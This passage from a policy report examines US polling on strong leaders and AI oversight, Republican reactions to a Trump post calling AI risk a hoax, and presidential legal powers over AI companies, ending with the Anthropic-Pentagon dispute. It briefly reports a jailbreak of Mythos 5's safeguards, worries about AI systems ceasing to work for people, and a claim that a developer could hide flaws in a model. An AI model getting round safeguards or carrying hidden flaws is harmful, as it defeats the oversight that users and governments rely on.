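Other surveys use the vaguer description of a leader who breaks rules. Ipsos' *Support for populist ideas remains strong* found in 2025 that 47% of people across 31 countries thought their country needed such a leader. In October 2025, pollsters for Vanderbilt University's AmericasBarometer survey asked 1,600 Americans about having a strong leader "even if the leader bends the rules to get things done". According to the Environics Institute's *Public support for autocratic leaders in Canada and the USA*, 37% called this good and 37% called it bad, compared with 21% and 44% in 2021.

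Most of the increase came from Republicans, whose support rose by about 34 points between 2023 and 2025, to 58%, according to Good Authority's *More Republicans now support “strong leaders” who “bend the rules”* (2026). In 2023, when Biden was president, more Democrats than Republicans supported the idea. Among men aged 18 to 34, support rose from 30% in 2021 to 59% in 2025.

### What respondents may mean by it

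South Korea is a good example of how much a question's wording matters. In the Ipsos survey, 75% of South Koreans said their country needed a strong leader who breaks the rules. In Pew's survey two years earlier, only a minority favored a leader free from parliament and the courts. Opinion may have shifted, but it would be odd if South Koreans had suddenly embraced unchecked power after their president declared martial law in December 2024 and parliament impeached him for it. Many probably wanted someone who would get past political deadlock.

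"Breaking the rules" can mean anything from ignoring a tedious procedure to ignoring a court. AmericasBarometer respondents also considered specific abuses, which helps separate these meanings. Only small minorities of Americans thought their leaders should be able to ignore judicial decisions they consider unfair, censor critical media, or limit the voice and vote of opposition parties. Among Republicans, opponents of each power outnumbered supporters by 4 to 10 points. So many of the people who liked a leader bending the rules still wanted courts that could stop him.

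The phrase also brings Trump to mind. PRRI's *Trump's Unprecedented Actions Deepen Asymmetric Divides* reports that a majority of Americans agreed that he was a "dangerous dictator" whose power should be limited, while fewer saw him as a "strong leader". His supporters and opponents have argued over that label for a decade, so Americans who are asked about a "strong leader" in a survey may be saying whether they like Trump. The swing in Republican answers after he returned to office suggests that many respondents were doing this.

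People can also call a system good without preferring it. Majorities in every country Pew surveyed, including India, said that representative democracy was a good way to govern. Since two-thirds of Indians also approved of an unchecked leader, at least one Indian in six must have approved of both. A median of 58% approved of rule by experts, more than twice the figure for a strong leader. If these answers are relevant to AI at all, they suggest that people would rather leave it to experts than to a strong leader.

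Some people also change their minds. The Democracy Fund asked many of the same Americans the same questions over several years. The UnPopulist's *Americans May Be Turning Against Representative Democracy* reports that a quarter or less favored a strong leader free of checks and balances, but calls most Americans "fickle lovers of democratic principles".

### Do people who want a strong leader want one for AI?

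A person who mistrusts regulators might well prefer a strong leader, and Ipsos (2025) describes deep mistrust of traditional institutions as uniting populists of the left and right. Testing this link properly requires asking the same people about both AI oversight and strong leaders. The results above come from separate surveys, so they can't test it properly, but they can still rule some things out.

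In late 2025, 37% of American adults favored a strong leader who bends the rules, and 11% of voters wanted the president to oversee AI. Even if all of those 11% also favored a strong leader, roughly 70% of the people who favored one (26 of the 37 points) would have named someone else to oversee AI, or no one. The samples of adults and voters differ a little, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

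More than 11% of voters could agree with Trump's post, however. Fox News asked its question nine months before he wrote it, and a voter who picked the technology industry might also believe that AI needs no new laws as long as a capable president is watching. Still, the comparison shows that support for strong leaders in general can't be treated as support for a president who controls AI.

People who distrust institutions don't necessarily want a strong leader. In Pew's 2023 survey, 66% of Americans were dissatisfied with how democracy was working, while 32% thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be good, according to ArcaMax. At least half of the dissatisfied therefore didn't favor either. In the Ipsos survey, Germans were the most likely to say their society was broken (77%) and the least likely to want a leader who breaks the rules (24%).

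Countries' support for a strong leader doesn't match their trust in national AI regulation either. India and Germany differ widely in support for a strong leader, yet in both countries about two-thirds or more of the public trusted their own country to regulate AI.

The closest evidence of a link between views on strong leaders and trust in AI regulators comes from supporters of right-wing populist parties in Europe. In 2023, 24% of Germans who favored the Alternative for Germany (AfD) called rule by an unchecked leader very bad, compared with 54% of those who viewed the party unfavorably. In 2025, 43% of AfD supporters trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of other Germans.

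The Pew surveys don't show that wanting a strong leader makes people distrust AI regulators. Pew interviewed different people in the two years, and AfD supporters have many reasons unrelated to AI to distrust the EU. Supporters of the AfD, France's National Rally, Spain's Vox and several similar parties were also more likely than other people in their countries to trust the United States to regulate AI, which suggests that populists don't distrust all regulators. They seem to have trusted the government whose politics they liked, much as American partisans did when the presidency changed parties.

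Pew's results don't show that populist voters oppose AI regulation, because Pew asked whom people trusted to regulate AI. Someone who distrusts the EU may want strict rules from their own government. A person can even want a strong leader because he would impose such rules, as Xi has in China.

Any link between the two attitudes could also depend on who is president. Good Authority notes that a Democratic victory in 2028 would help show whether Republicans want strong leaders in general or only Trump.

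## Does a leader's word change what voters and lawmakers think about AI?

A leader's word can change opinion, and AI seems like a subject where it should, because most people know little about it. But when Trump posted in September 2026 that fears of AI were a hoax, a noticeable number of Republicans did not agree. Political scientists would call his post an elite cue, a signal from a politician or party that people use to form an opinion on an unfamiliar subject. The post seems to have persuaded few of his supporters, which needs explaining because experiments show that his cues can change their views substantially.

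### When people follow a cue

Following a cue is often sensible, since a voter with no time to read a bill on frontier models can adopt a trusted politician's view of it. This account of public opinion goes back to the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 work. Drawing on later research, *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025) reports that cues are more effective when the issue is complex, when the person knows or cares little about politics, or when the cue resembles what the person already believes.

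Party cues also have more influence when the party's politicians agree. When they disagree, a supporter can follow the one who already shares their view. Even so, the theory doesn't predict very well how much a given cue will change people's views. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, point out that the influence of party cues varies dramatically between contexts, and that earlier tests of possible explanations gave mixed results.

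The effect of a leader's cues is hard to measure because a Republican who agrees with Trump about taxes may have held that view first. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, got around this by using issues on which Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions, such as the minimum wage. They could truthfully tell some respondents that he backed a liberal policy and others that he backed a conservative one.

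Strong Republicans and self-described conservatives were among the most likely to accept Trump's position, whether it was liberal or conservative, along with people who approved of him and people who knew little about politics. Someone who is a Republican out of conservative principle should reject a liberal policy no matter who supports it, so Barber and Pope concluded that group loyalty motivates opinion more than ideology does.

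On that evidence, Trump should have been able to lead many Republicans on AI, since so many of them had no opinion of his AI policy. But the experiment told people his position and then asked for theirs. Outside a survey, many people never hear his position, and those who do may hear another Republican contradict it. People may also change their view of the minimum wage to match a leader's more easily than they stop fearing AI because he says there is nothing to fear.

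### What happens when a survey names Trump

The closest thing to this experiment on AI is a POLITICO poll of 2,093 adults from January 2026. One question asked about a plan to build more data centers in the United States. Another asked about a push by Trump to develop AI models by building data centers across the country. Support was much lower for the second version, as Plautz and Marshall (2026) reported in *What do people know about data centers?*

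| Support for building data centers | Trump not named | Trump and AI named |
|---|---|---|
| Harris voters in 2024 | 49% | 28% |
| Undecided midterm voters | 36% | 15% |
| Women | 41% | 26% |
| Men | 58% | 46% |

These drops are too large to be due to chance, but the second question added both Trump and AI, so the poll can't clearly separate their effects. Barry Rabe, a public policy professor whom Plautz and Marshall interviewed, thought both had negative associations. He thought Trump's name mattered more because the shift was largest among Democrats and undecided voters. That is plausible, but Democrats are also more worried about AI, so mentioning AI could have produced some of the same pattern.

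When the question didn't name Trump, 61% of his voters supported the plan. The article doesn't report their support when it did name him. Support fell by 12 points among men and 15 among women, compared with 21 among Harris voters and undecideds, so it must have fallen less among other groups, probably including Trump voters. Even if his name won some of them over, it cost the plan more supporters than it gained.

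Many Democrats will evidently support a policy they like even when it is linked to Trump. The Rainey Center told voters that Trump had announced a pledge requiring technology companies to generate their own electricity for data centers, so that residents' bills would not rise. The pledge had the support of 56% of voters, including 46% of Democrats, and only 14% of voters opposed it.

However, the survey doesn't show how his name affected the result, because it doesn't include a comparison with a version that left him out. A poll by Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group, has the same limitation. The group told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans in Congress were the main backers of a bill to stop states from regulating AI. In response, 71% wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it, but many of them might have said so without being told who backed the bill.

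### What the message does without the leader

To measure a leader's influence, researchers also need to know how persuasive the message is without the leader. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement. They invented the statements so that nobody would connect them with a real leader.

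Among participants who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, while the balanced one raised it by 4.0 and the pessimistic one by 6.7, more than twice the effect of the optimistic one. The statements were about jobs and the economy, not rogue AI, but if something similar holds for other risks, Trump chose the less persuasive message.

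People who read the optimistic or balanced statement were also about 3 points less willing to sign a petition on the subject. Reassurance from a leader might therefore reduce the pressure for new laws slightly more than it changes people's minds about them. That would still help a president who didn't want Congress to act.

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters real quotations with the speakers' names removed. Forty-four percent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man", compared with 35% for David Sacks's call to cut red tape so American companies could win. Pope Leo XIV's plea for AI developers to "cultivate moral discernment" drew the most agreement, at 60%, though it asks for so little that it is hard to oppose.

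The survey came from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes blocking state AI laws, and the quotations cover such different topics that their ranking is weak evidence. Still, a Republican who attacks AI companies seems to start with a more popular message than one who defends them, and Trump's name would have had to make up the difference.

### How Republicans in Congress answered the post

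Lawmakers need cues less than voters do, since they have staff, hearings and lobbyists to inform them. They also send cues to their own supporters. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws in three states. They found broad support across parties, partly because AI did not yet have established partisan cues for lawmakers to follow. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted took part, but the case studies support the same conclusion. The researchers also found that cooperation became harder later, as AI became tied to issues the parties already fought over.

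Trump's post could have completed that process, since it told Republicans that the danger was a hoax while Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, was calling for slower development. But Senate Majority Leader John Thune told reporters the same day that "Congress has a job to do" and that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him.

Thune had good reason not to wait for a cue. According to Kight and colleagues, he had worked on AI legislation for years and had discussed his bill with Senator Klobuchar two days before the post. He didn't take the opposite side either, since he wanted a "light touch", mentioned the race with China, and complained that some people always imagine the worst case.

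House Speaker Mike Johnson was more cautious. He said that "we may need to do something", but added that guardrails already existed and that corporate responsibility was a big part of the answer. He then defended Trump's hoax claim by limiting it to the prediction that everyone would be dead in ten years. By the end of the month he, like Trump, preferred a voluntary framework. He may have been following the president, or he may have held that view all along, since his first comments already leaned that way.

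Others contradicted Trump openly. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news network MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). "It's not a hoax," said Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina. Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina agreed, and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said lawmakers shouldn't be "cavalier". Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana worried about "the Terminator risk", in which AI systems stop working for people.

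A dozen or so lawmakers is around 5% of the roughly 270 Republicans who were in Congress, and those who agree to discuss a disagreement with the president are not a random sample. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes other Republicans on Capitol Hill who dismissed the warnings as a money grab. But Republicans rarely contradict Trump by name, and the first group did so within days, on a subject he had just posted about several times.

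Hawley went furthest. He had already introduced a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, to create a federal program for evaluating advanced AI, and at a hearing around the time of the Accord he called for companies to be liable for harm their models cause. Democrats praised him for it, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). Hawley had fought technology companies for years over social media and chatbots that endanger children, so his position is weak evidence that the events of September changed minds. It does show that a Republican who usually supports Trump could oppose him on AI without breaking with the party.

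These lawmakers objected to different things. Tillis and Norman disputed the word "hoax", while Thune, Hawley and Representative Nick Langworthy of New York disputed the word "only" by giving Congress a role. None of them is on record saying Trump lacked the strength or intelligence for the job. Kight and colleagues reported that Republicans weren't questioning his ability to lead the country's approach to AI regulation.

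So they could accept the September 14 post's praise of Trump and still reject its claim that laws were unnecessary. Observers could not distinguish this from private doubt about his fitness, because questioning a president's policy is much safer for a member of his party than questioning his IQ.

### Blaming the companies and the advisers

Tillis offered one way to disagree with Trump and stay on his side. He said that "anybody telling the president this is a hoax" should look at what Anthropic and other AI leaders had seen, which implied that the fault lay with whoever had misinformed Trump. People have long criticized rulers this way. Russian peasants who rebelled against the czar's officials, for example, often insisted that the czar himself knew nothing of the abuses.

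Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told Mitchell (2026), in *Can Trump Save Public Perception of Data Centers?*, that "Big Tech oligarchs" had tried to muscle local communities and had been at their ugliest in the rural areas where Trump is strongest. Bannon was "adamantly opposed" to data centers unless the companies could make a compelling case for them. Trump was promoting data centers at the time, but Bannon said it was up to the industry, not the president, to persuade people.

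Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said that the industry had done a "terrible job" of explaining itself, but he used the complaint for a different purpose than Bannon, who thought the policy itself might be bad. Bessent's version suggests that the policy is fine and that explaining data centers better will fix the problem.

Sacks is another natural target because he is an AI investor as well as a White House adviser. The Tech Oversight Project's newsletter *The New Political Costs of AI and Data Centers Emerge* (2026) calls the December order against state AI laws the "Trump-Sacks" order. The group campaigns against large technology companies, so the label may be tactical. A critic who wants Republican allies has good reason to put some of the blame on someone other than Trump.

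A leader's word can sway voters less when they learn that a lobbyist or donor is behind it. In survey experiments on other subjects, partisans followed their party less when they learned that interest groups or donors had influenced its position, even though they still thought its arguments were better than the other side's. A Republican who believes that Sacks or the AI companies wrote Trump's AI policy can likewise reject it and still support Trump.

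This defense protects Trump's standing, but supporters who use it concede, perhaps without noticing, that his judgment is only as good as the advice he gets. It is unclear how many voters reason this way, because Tillis, Bannon and Bessent are all professional politicians or commentators who can't attack Trump without significant risk to themselves.

### Why didn't more Republicans follow him?

Republicans had heard mixed messages about AI from their party long before September. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's efforts to override state AI laws and had tried to pass an AI "bill of rights". The Trump administration told Republican legislators in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) reports both disputes and quotes Dean Ball, lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, as saying that Republican voters generally "are not buying" the idea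 that no regulation is best.

Trump sent mixed messages too. He had called for some safeguards in May and allowed for guardrails the day before the post. This explanation fits the polls well, because a voter who hears contradictory cues is likely to answer "not sure", as 42% of Republicans did. It also fits the theory, under which a party's cues lose force when its leaders disagree.

Trump may still have influenced Republicans. In May 2026, 44% of them said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats, according to Axios (2026). This is consistent with some Republicans following a president who had promoted AI all year, though people may also have warmed to AI because they used it more. A president's repeated enthusiasm may influence voters more than a single angry post does.

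Residents can object to a local data center without taking their cue from a politician. Trump spent much of 2026 promoting data centers, yet his voters' support for having one nearby fell from 45% in January to 34% in July, according to BTW Media. Among Harris voters it fell from 36% to 22%. Trump's backing may have slowed the decline among his own voters, but it didn't stop it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months.

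Researchers at Harvard's Salata Institute found that the expected effect on a community's quality of life was nearly three times as important to people's views of data centers as anything else they measured, including electricity prices. An argument about beating China doesn't address that concern. But local anger about data centers is a poor explanation of what happened in Congress in the week of the post, because Kennedy's reference to the Terminator wasn't about noise from a building.

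AI executives compete with political leaders as messengers, and the evidence that they change minds is better for lawmakers than for voters. Tillis pointed to what Anthropic and others had seen, which suggests that he had heard the industry's warnings and believed them. It probably helped that the executives seemed to be asking for limits on themselves. Anthropic was also not an obviously partisan source. In the reputation ranking Axios reported in May, Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of the company differed by only one point, even after its fight with the administration.

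The same warnings backfired with other Republicans, who took them as proof that the companies wanted something. People who distrust the AI companies can take the warnings as an admission or as a sales pitch, and members of Congress reacted in both ways within days. Executives' warnings can compete with Trump's cue, but they won't reliably outweigh it.

Politicians also linked the AI debate to the approaching election. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America", a judgment about votes rather than about whether AI is dangerous. A memo that NOTUS obtained advised Republicans to signal to voters, especially young ones, that they "do not side with Big Tech". Johnson, by contrast, suspected that the campaign had produced the alarm itself, since the election was 49 days away.

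Electoral fear can't be the whole explanation, though. Of the senators who spoke most clearly, Thune, Cramer, Kennedy and Hawley were not up for election until 2028 or 2030, and Tillis was retiring. They may have wanted to protect their party's majority, and Tillis had less to fear from Trump than most. But they don't fit the idea that candidates distance themselves from an unpopular president for fear of losing their own seats. That idea fits House members better, because they face voters every two years.

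No survey asked Republicans whose position on AI they had heard, so I think mixed messages remain a possible explanation for voters' views, but the hardest one to prove.

### What the November midterms can show

The Democrats' win in the November 2026 midterms is poor evidence of what voters thought of Trump's AI policy. A president's party usually loses seats at midterm elections, and few voters had named AI as the country's biggest issue. Trump's post, his general unpopularity and the price of electricity could all have affected the vote, and the totals can't separate their effects.

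Many voters also had no clear choice on AI. In March, Sanders and Schneier complained in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) that few leaders in either party were taking a strong stand. On data centers, the parties were moving in the same direction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, announced restrictions in August after hearing from angry constituents. Republican candidates such as Ken Paxton in Texas and Mike Rogers in Michigan also distanced themselves from the industry.

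Pre-election polls suggest that the issue could lose a candidate votes. In one poll reported by POLITICO (2026), 20% of Democrats said they would be less likely to back a Democrat who supported a data center, and 7% said the same about one who opposed it. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in Republican states prefer candidates who would regulate AI companies. But survey questions about AI make people think about it, and in November voters were also thinking about other issues.

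A better test would compare Republican candidates with one another. If those who favored AI rules consistently did better than their party usually does in the same districts, and those who repeated Trump's line did worse, that would be some evidence that the position mattered. It would not be proof, because candidates choose their positions, and a cautious candidate in a close race may differ in many other ways from a loyal one in a safe seat. Local votes on particular data centers are easier to interpret, but they measure opinion about data centers, not about whether a president can keep AI safe.

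The campaign is better evidence of what politicians believed about voters. Shapiro, Paxton and Rogers all judged that being close to the data center industry was a risk, and their careers were at stake if they were wrong. The next Congress will also help show whether the Republicans who contradicted Trump in September acted out of conviction or fear of losing votes. If they still support binding rules in 2027, with the next election more than a year away, the midterms will not explain their support.

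## What power does a US president have over AI companies without a new law?

Thune and other Republicans wanted Congress to write rules for AI, but Trump wrote on September 14 that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power. He was partly right, because a president can already force a company to withdraw an AI model, as Trump's administration did in June 2026. But no existing statute clearly lets a president stop a company from training a model in the United States, or require companies to get his approval for every new model.

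The table lists the powers a president would be most likely to use. They come largely from statutes that Congress usually wrote for purposes other than AI.

| Power | Main statute | Could it stop training? | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Only by keeping foreign staff off the project | Yes for foreign users, and in June 2026 for everyone |
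| Government purchasing | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | No | No, though it can cost a company a lot of money |
| Defense production | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Possibly, by redirecting computing power | Probably not |
| Emergency economic powers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | Only by cutting off foreign money or suppliers | Mostly for foreign customers |
| Consumer protection | Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 | No | Possibly, with evidence of deception or likely harm |
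| Computer crime | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 | No | No |

### Export controls

Anthropic released the model Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It was a limited version of Mythos 5, which the company had mostly kept from the public because it was so good at hacking. Officials became alarmed when another company claimed to have gotten around Mythos' safeguards, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreigner could use either model. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

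Anthropic took both models offline the same day, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Americans lost access too, probably because the company couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign. Lutnick withdrew the controls after a joint review with Anthropic, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

This is the best evidence for Trump's claim. The government acted three days after the release, much faster than Congress could have. Trump may have had this episode in mind when he claimed to have stopped AI "people" from doing bad things. But the administration could not get its way just by asking. Anthropic turned down a request and then obeyed a letter backed by a statute.

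That statute lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Giving such technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, according to Lawfare. The department can also skip the usual public comment period by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. Just Security reports that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China, but Mayer Brown calls their use for AI models unprecedented.

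It isn't clear that the law goes that far. When someone abroad types a question to Fable, the model stays on a server and only the answer is sent abroad. Harvard Law Review considers it unsettled whether the company has exported anything. The procedure was also minimal. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one.

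Kessler's answer was open to challenge. The letter cited the act's section on emerging technologies, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, a report by Cyber Security News. That section requires the president to set up an interagency process to identify such technologies. But the act also exempts export decisions from ordinary court review, so a company that objects has few ways to contest them.

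Export control has large gaps as a guardrail. It would do little about a dangerous model that an American company used only internally, with American staff. It also works badly once a company has published a model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies. The government may also not know what to look for. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved it before the release. If that is true, the administration reversed its own judgment within days. The new information about the jailbreak may have justified the reversal, but a president who relies on this power needs good tests before a release as well as the ability to send a letter quickly afterward.

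### Purchasing, production and emergencies

The government can stop buying a company's models. Two statutes on supply chain risk also let it exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Neither step prevents the company from training a model or selling it to everyone else, so the power depends on how much the company wants the government's business.

The Defense Production Act lets a president require companies to fill defense orders before other customers' orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. Congress wrote the act to get things made, so it is poorly suited to stopping work. A president could try to use the allocation power to move a data center from a training run to military work. That would be a bold reading of the act, which restricts presidential control over civilian markets unless a material is scarce and essential to defense.

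The Defense Production Act is better suited to gathering information. Biden's 2023 order, which Trump has since revoked, used it to make some developers notify the government before training very large models and share their safety tests. Such reports could warn a president about a dangerous model, but he would need some other power to block it. Congress also has to renew most of the act from time to time, so a president can't count on keeping those powers.

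A president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act only after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The president can then block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. These powers could cut an AI company off from foreign investors, customers or chip suppliers.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers foreign threats, and a president would struggle to describe an American company's own reckless model as one. China's theft of such a model would qualify more easily. The act also exempts "informational materials", and a company would surely argue that a chatbot's answers fit that exemption. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act doesn't authorize tariffs, which suggests that judges won't accept every creative use of it.

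### Consumer protection and computer crime

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the commission can act before anyone is hurt. For example, it could ask a judge to halt sales of a model if it had good evidence that the model leaked its users' bank details.

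The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already made companies destroy algorithms. In 2021, it required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Since the *Slaughter* decision, a president can fire FTC commissioners who won't bring the cases he wants.

But the commission has to prove its case about a particular product, and a consumer protection law is poorly suited to the worst dangers. If a model helped a terrorist make a weapon, most of the victims would not be the AI company's customers. The commission would have an easier case against a company that promised safety tests and skipped them, because that company would have deceived its customers.

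Trump's claim about criminal power fits computer-crime law best. Section 4 of his June executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. It names the laws on computer fraud, identity fraud and wire fraud. These laws work well against a person who uses an AI agent to attack a hospital's network.

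Laws against hacking work less well when nobody intended the break-in, as in the attack on Hugging Face in July. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, so a prosecutor would have trouble showing that anyone at OpenAI committed a crime. Private parties also can't sue under the act over negligently designed software. A president could threaten to prosecute careless developers, but he couldn't use the act to hold back a model merely because it might hack something.

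### Could a president require approval before release?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He argued that the army needed the steel. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. Judges still rely on the concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about them:

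- If Congress has authorized an action, the president's power is at its greatest, because he has his own authority and whatever Congress can delegate.
- If Congress has been silent, he has only his own constitutional powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result may depend on events.
- If the action goes against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress can't take away.

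Jackson thought Truman had acted against the will of Congress, which in 1947 had considered granting a power to seize plants and decided not to.

If a president ordered AI companies not to release any frontier model until the National Security Agency (NSA) approved it, his lawyers would try to show that Congress had authorized the order. Their best argument would rest on the export law. Lutnick's letter already imposed something like an approval requirement on two models, and the department could send a similar letter to every frontier company. The argument is plausible for foreign users, but releasing a model to an American citizen in Ohio is not an export under any normal reading, and the order would cover that release too.

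For American users, the order would probably fall into the area where Congress has been silent, so the president would have to rely on his constitutional role as commander in chief. That argument failed for Truman in wartime, and an AI company is no more part of the army than a steel mill was. Still, Jackson's emphasis on events leaves some room for emergency action. A judge might well let a president hold back one model for a week if officials had evidence that it was about to attack the power grid. A permanent approval system for the whole industry would be much harder to defend as a response to an emergency.

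If Congress passed a law that made testing voluntary, a presidential order requiring approval would contradict that law and almost certainly fail. The same order would have the strongest possible legal basis if Congress instead gave the government the power to block unsafe models, as Anthropic's Sarah Heck wanted. Companies could still argue that the First Amendment protects a model's output, and no statute would remove that objection.

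### What the June and December orders do

Trump's June 2 order, Executive Order 14409, doesn't try to make developers get approval for new models. The NSA's director decides which models it covers, based on secret tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

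The White House had considered going further. In May, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed that it was studying an order to block the release of unsafe models, according to the Miami Herald. OpenAI reportedly favored the idea, while Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reservations. Section 3(c) therefore looks at least partly like a political choice, and it doesn't show whether the president had the power to go further.

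A president can do most of what the order does without a vote in Congress. He can tell agencies to write tests, hire security specialists and share information about software flaws, and he can tell prosecutors which crimes to prioritize. He can also invite companies to cooperate, and many will. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* argues that the order goes further than Biden's in one respect by encouraging developers to hand over the models themselves. But a company can decline, and the order gives outsiders no right to sue if an agency fails to carry it out.

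Section 3(c) also gave companies little protection. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on Fable and Mythos. This didn't legally conflict with the order, because section 3(c) limits only what that section authorizes, and the department was using the export law. But a developer who had read the order as a promise of no licenses would have felt misled.

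The December 2025 order targets state AI laws instead. A president can't cancel a state law by order, although Security Management's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order, Attempting to Penalize States' Regulatory Efforts* describes this one as allowing the administration to "neutralize" state rules on AI. He can have the Justice Department challenge a state law in court and try to withhold some federal money from states whose laws he dislikes, and the order did both. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury. A judge has to decide whether such a law is valid, and until then a company that ignores it is taking a risk.

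Only Congress could override state AI laws broadly and quickly, and the White House asked it to do so in a framework for federal legislation published on March 20, 2026. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026) counts five of the framework's seven parts as calls for new federal action, on subjects such as child safety and fraud that uses AI. So six months before Trump wrote that AI needed no control beyond a strong and smart president, his staff had asked Congress for several new laws. They could have believed that existing law covered catastrophic risks but not child safety, though Trump did not make that distinction in his post.

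### The dispute over military use

The administration used or threatened to use several of its powers in its dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of Claude. Defense and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms banned the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system attacks people without human control. That autumn, the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

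At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If he refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin recounts the meeting in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

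Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies like the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition, but didn't name a law it would be breaking. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

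The formal paperwork followed in early March. According to Anthropic (2026), the Pentagon made two designations under different statutes:

- 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert them.
- 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing, lets agencies exclude sources that pose a supply chain risk.

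### The reasons on each side

The government's main argument was that a private company shouldn't have a veto over the armed forces. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had told him the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. Michael also said that Anthropic could put hidden flaws in future versions of Claude, and that the company's statements to the press had become hostile.

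Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, made a more moderate version of the case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argued that the military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of something the military depends on.

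Anthropic said that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that existing surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. It described its limits on Claude's use as facts about what the model could safely do rather than as advice on how to fight. It had no technical way to enforce them, because once the Pentagon had installed a version of Claude, Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

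### What the courts decided

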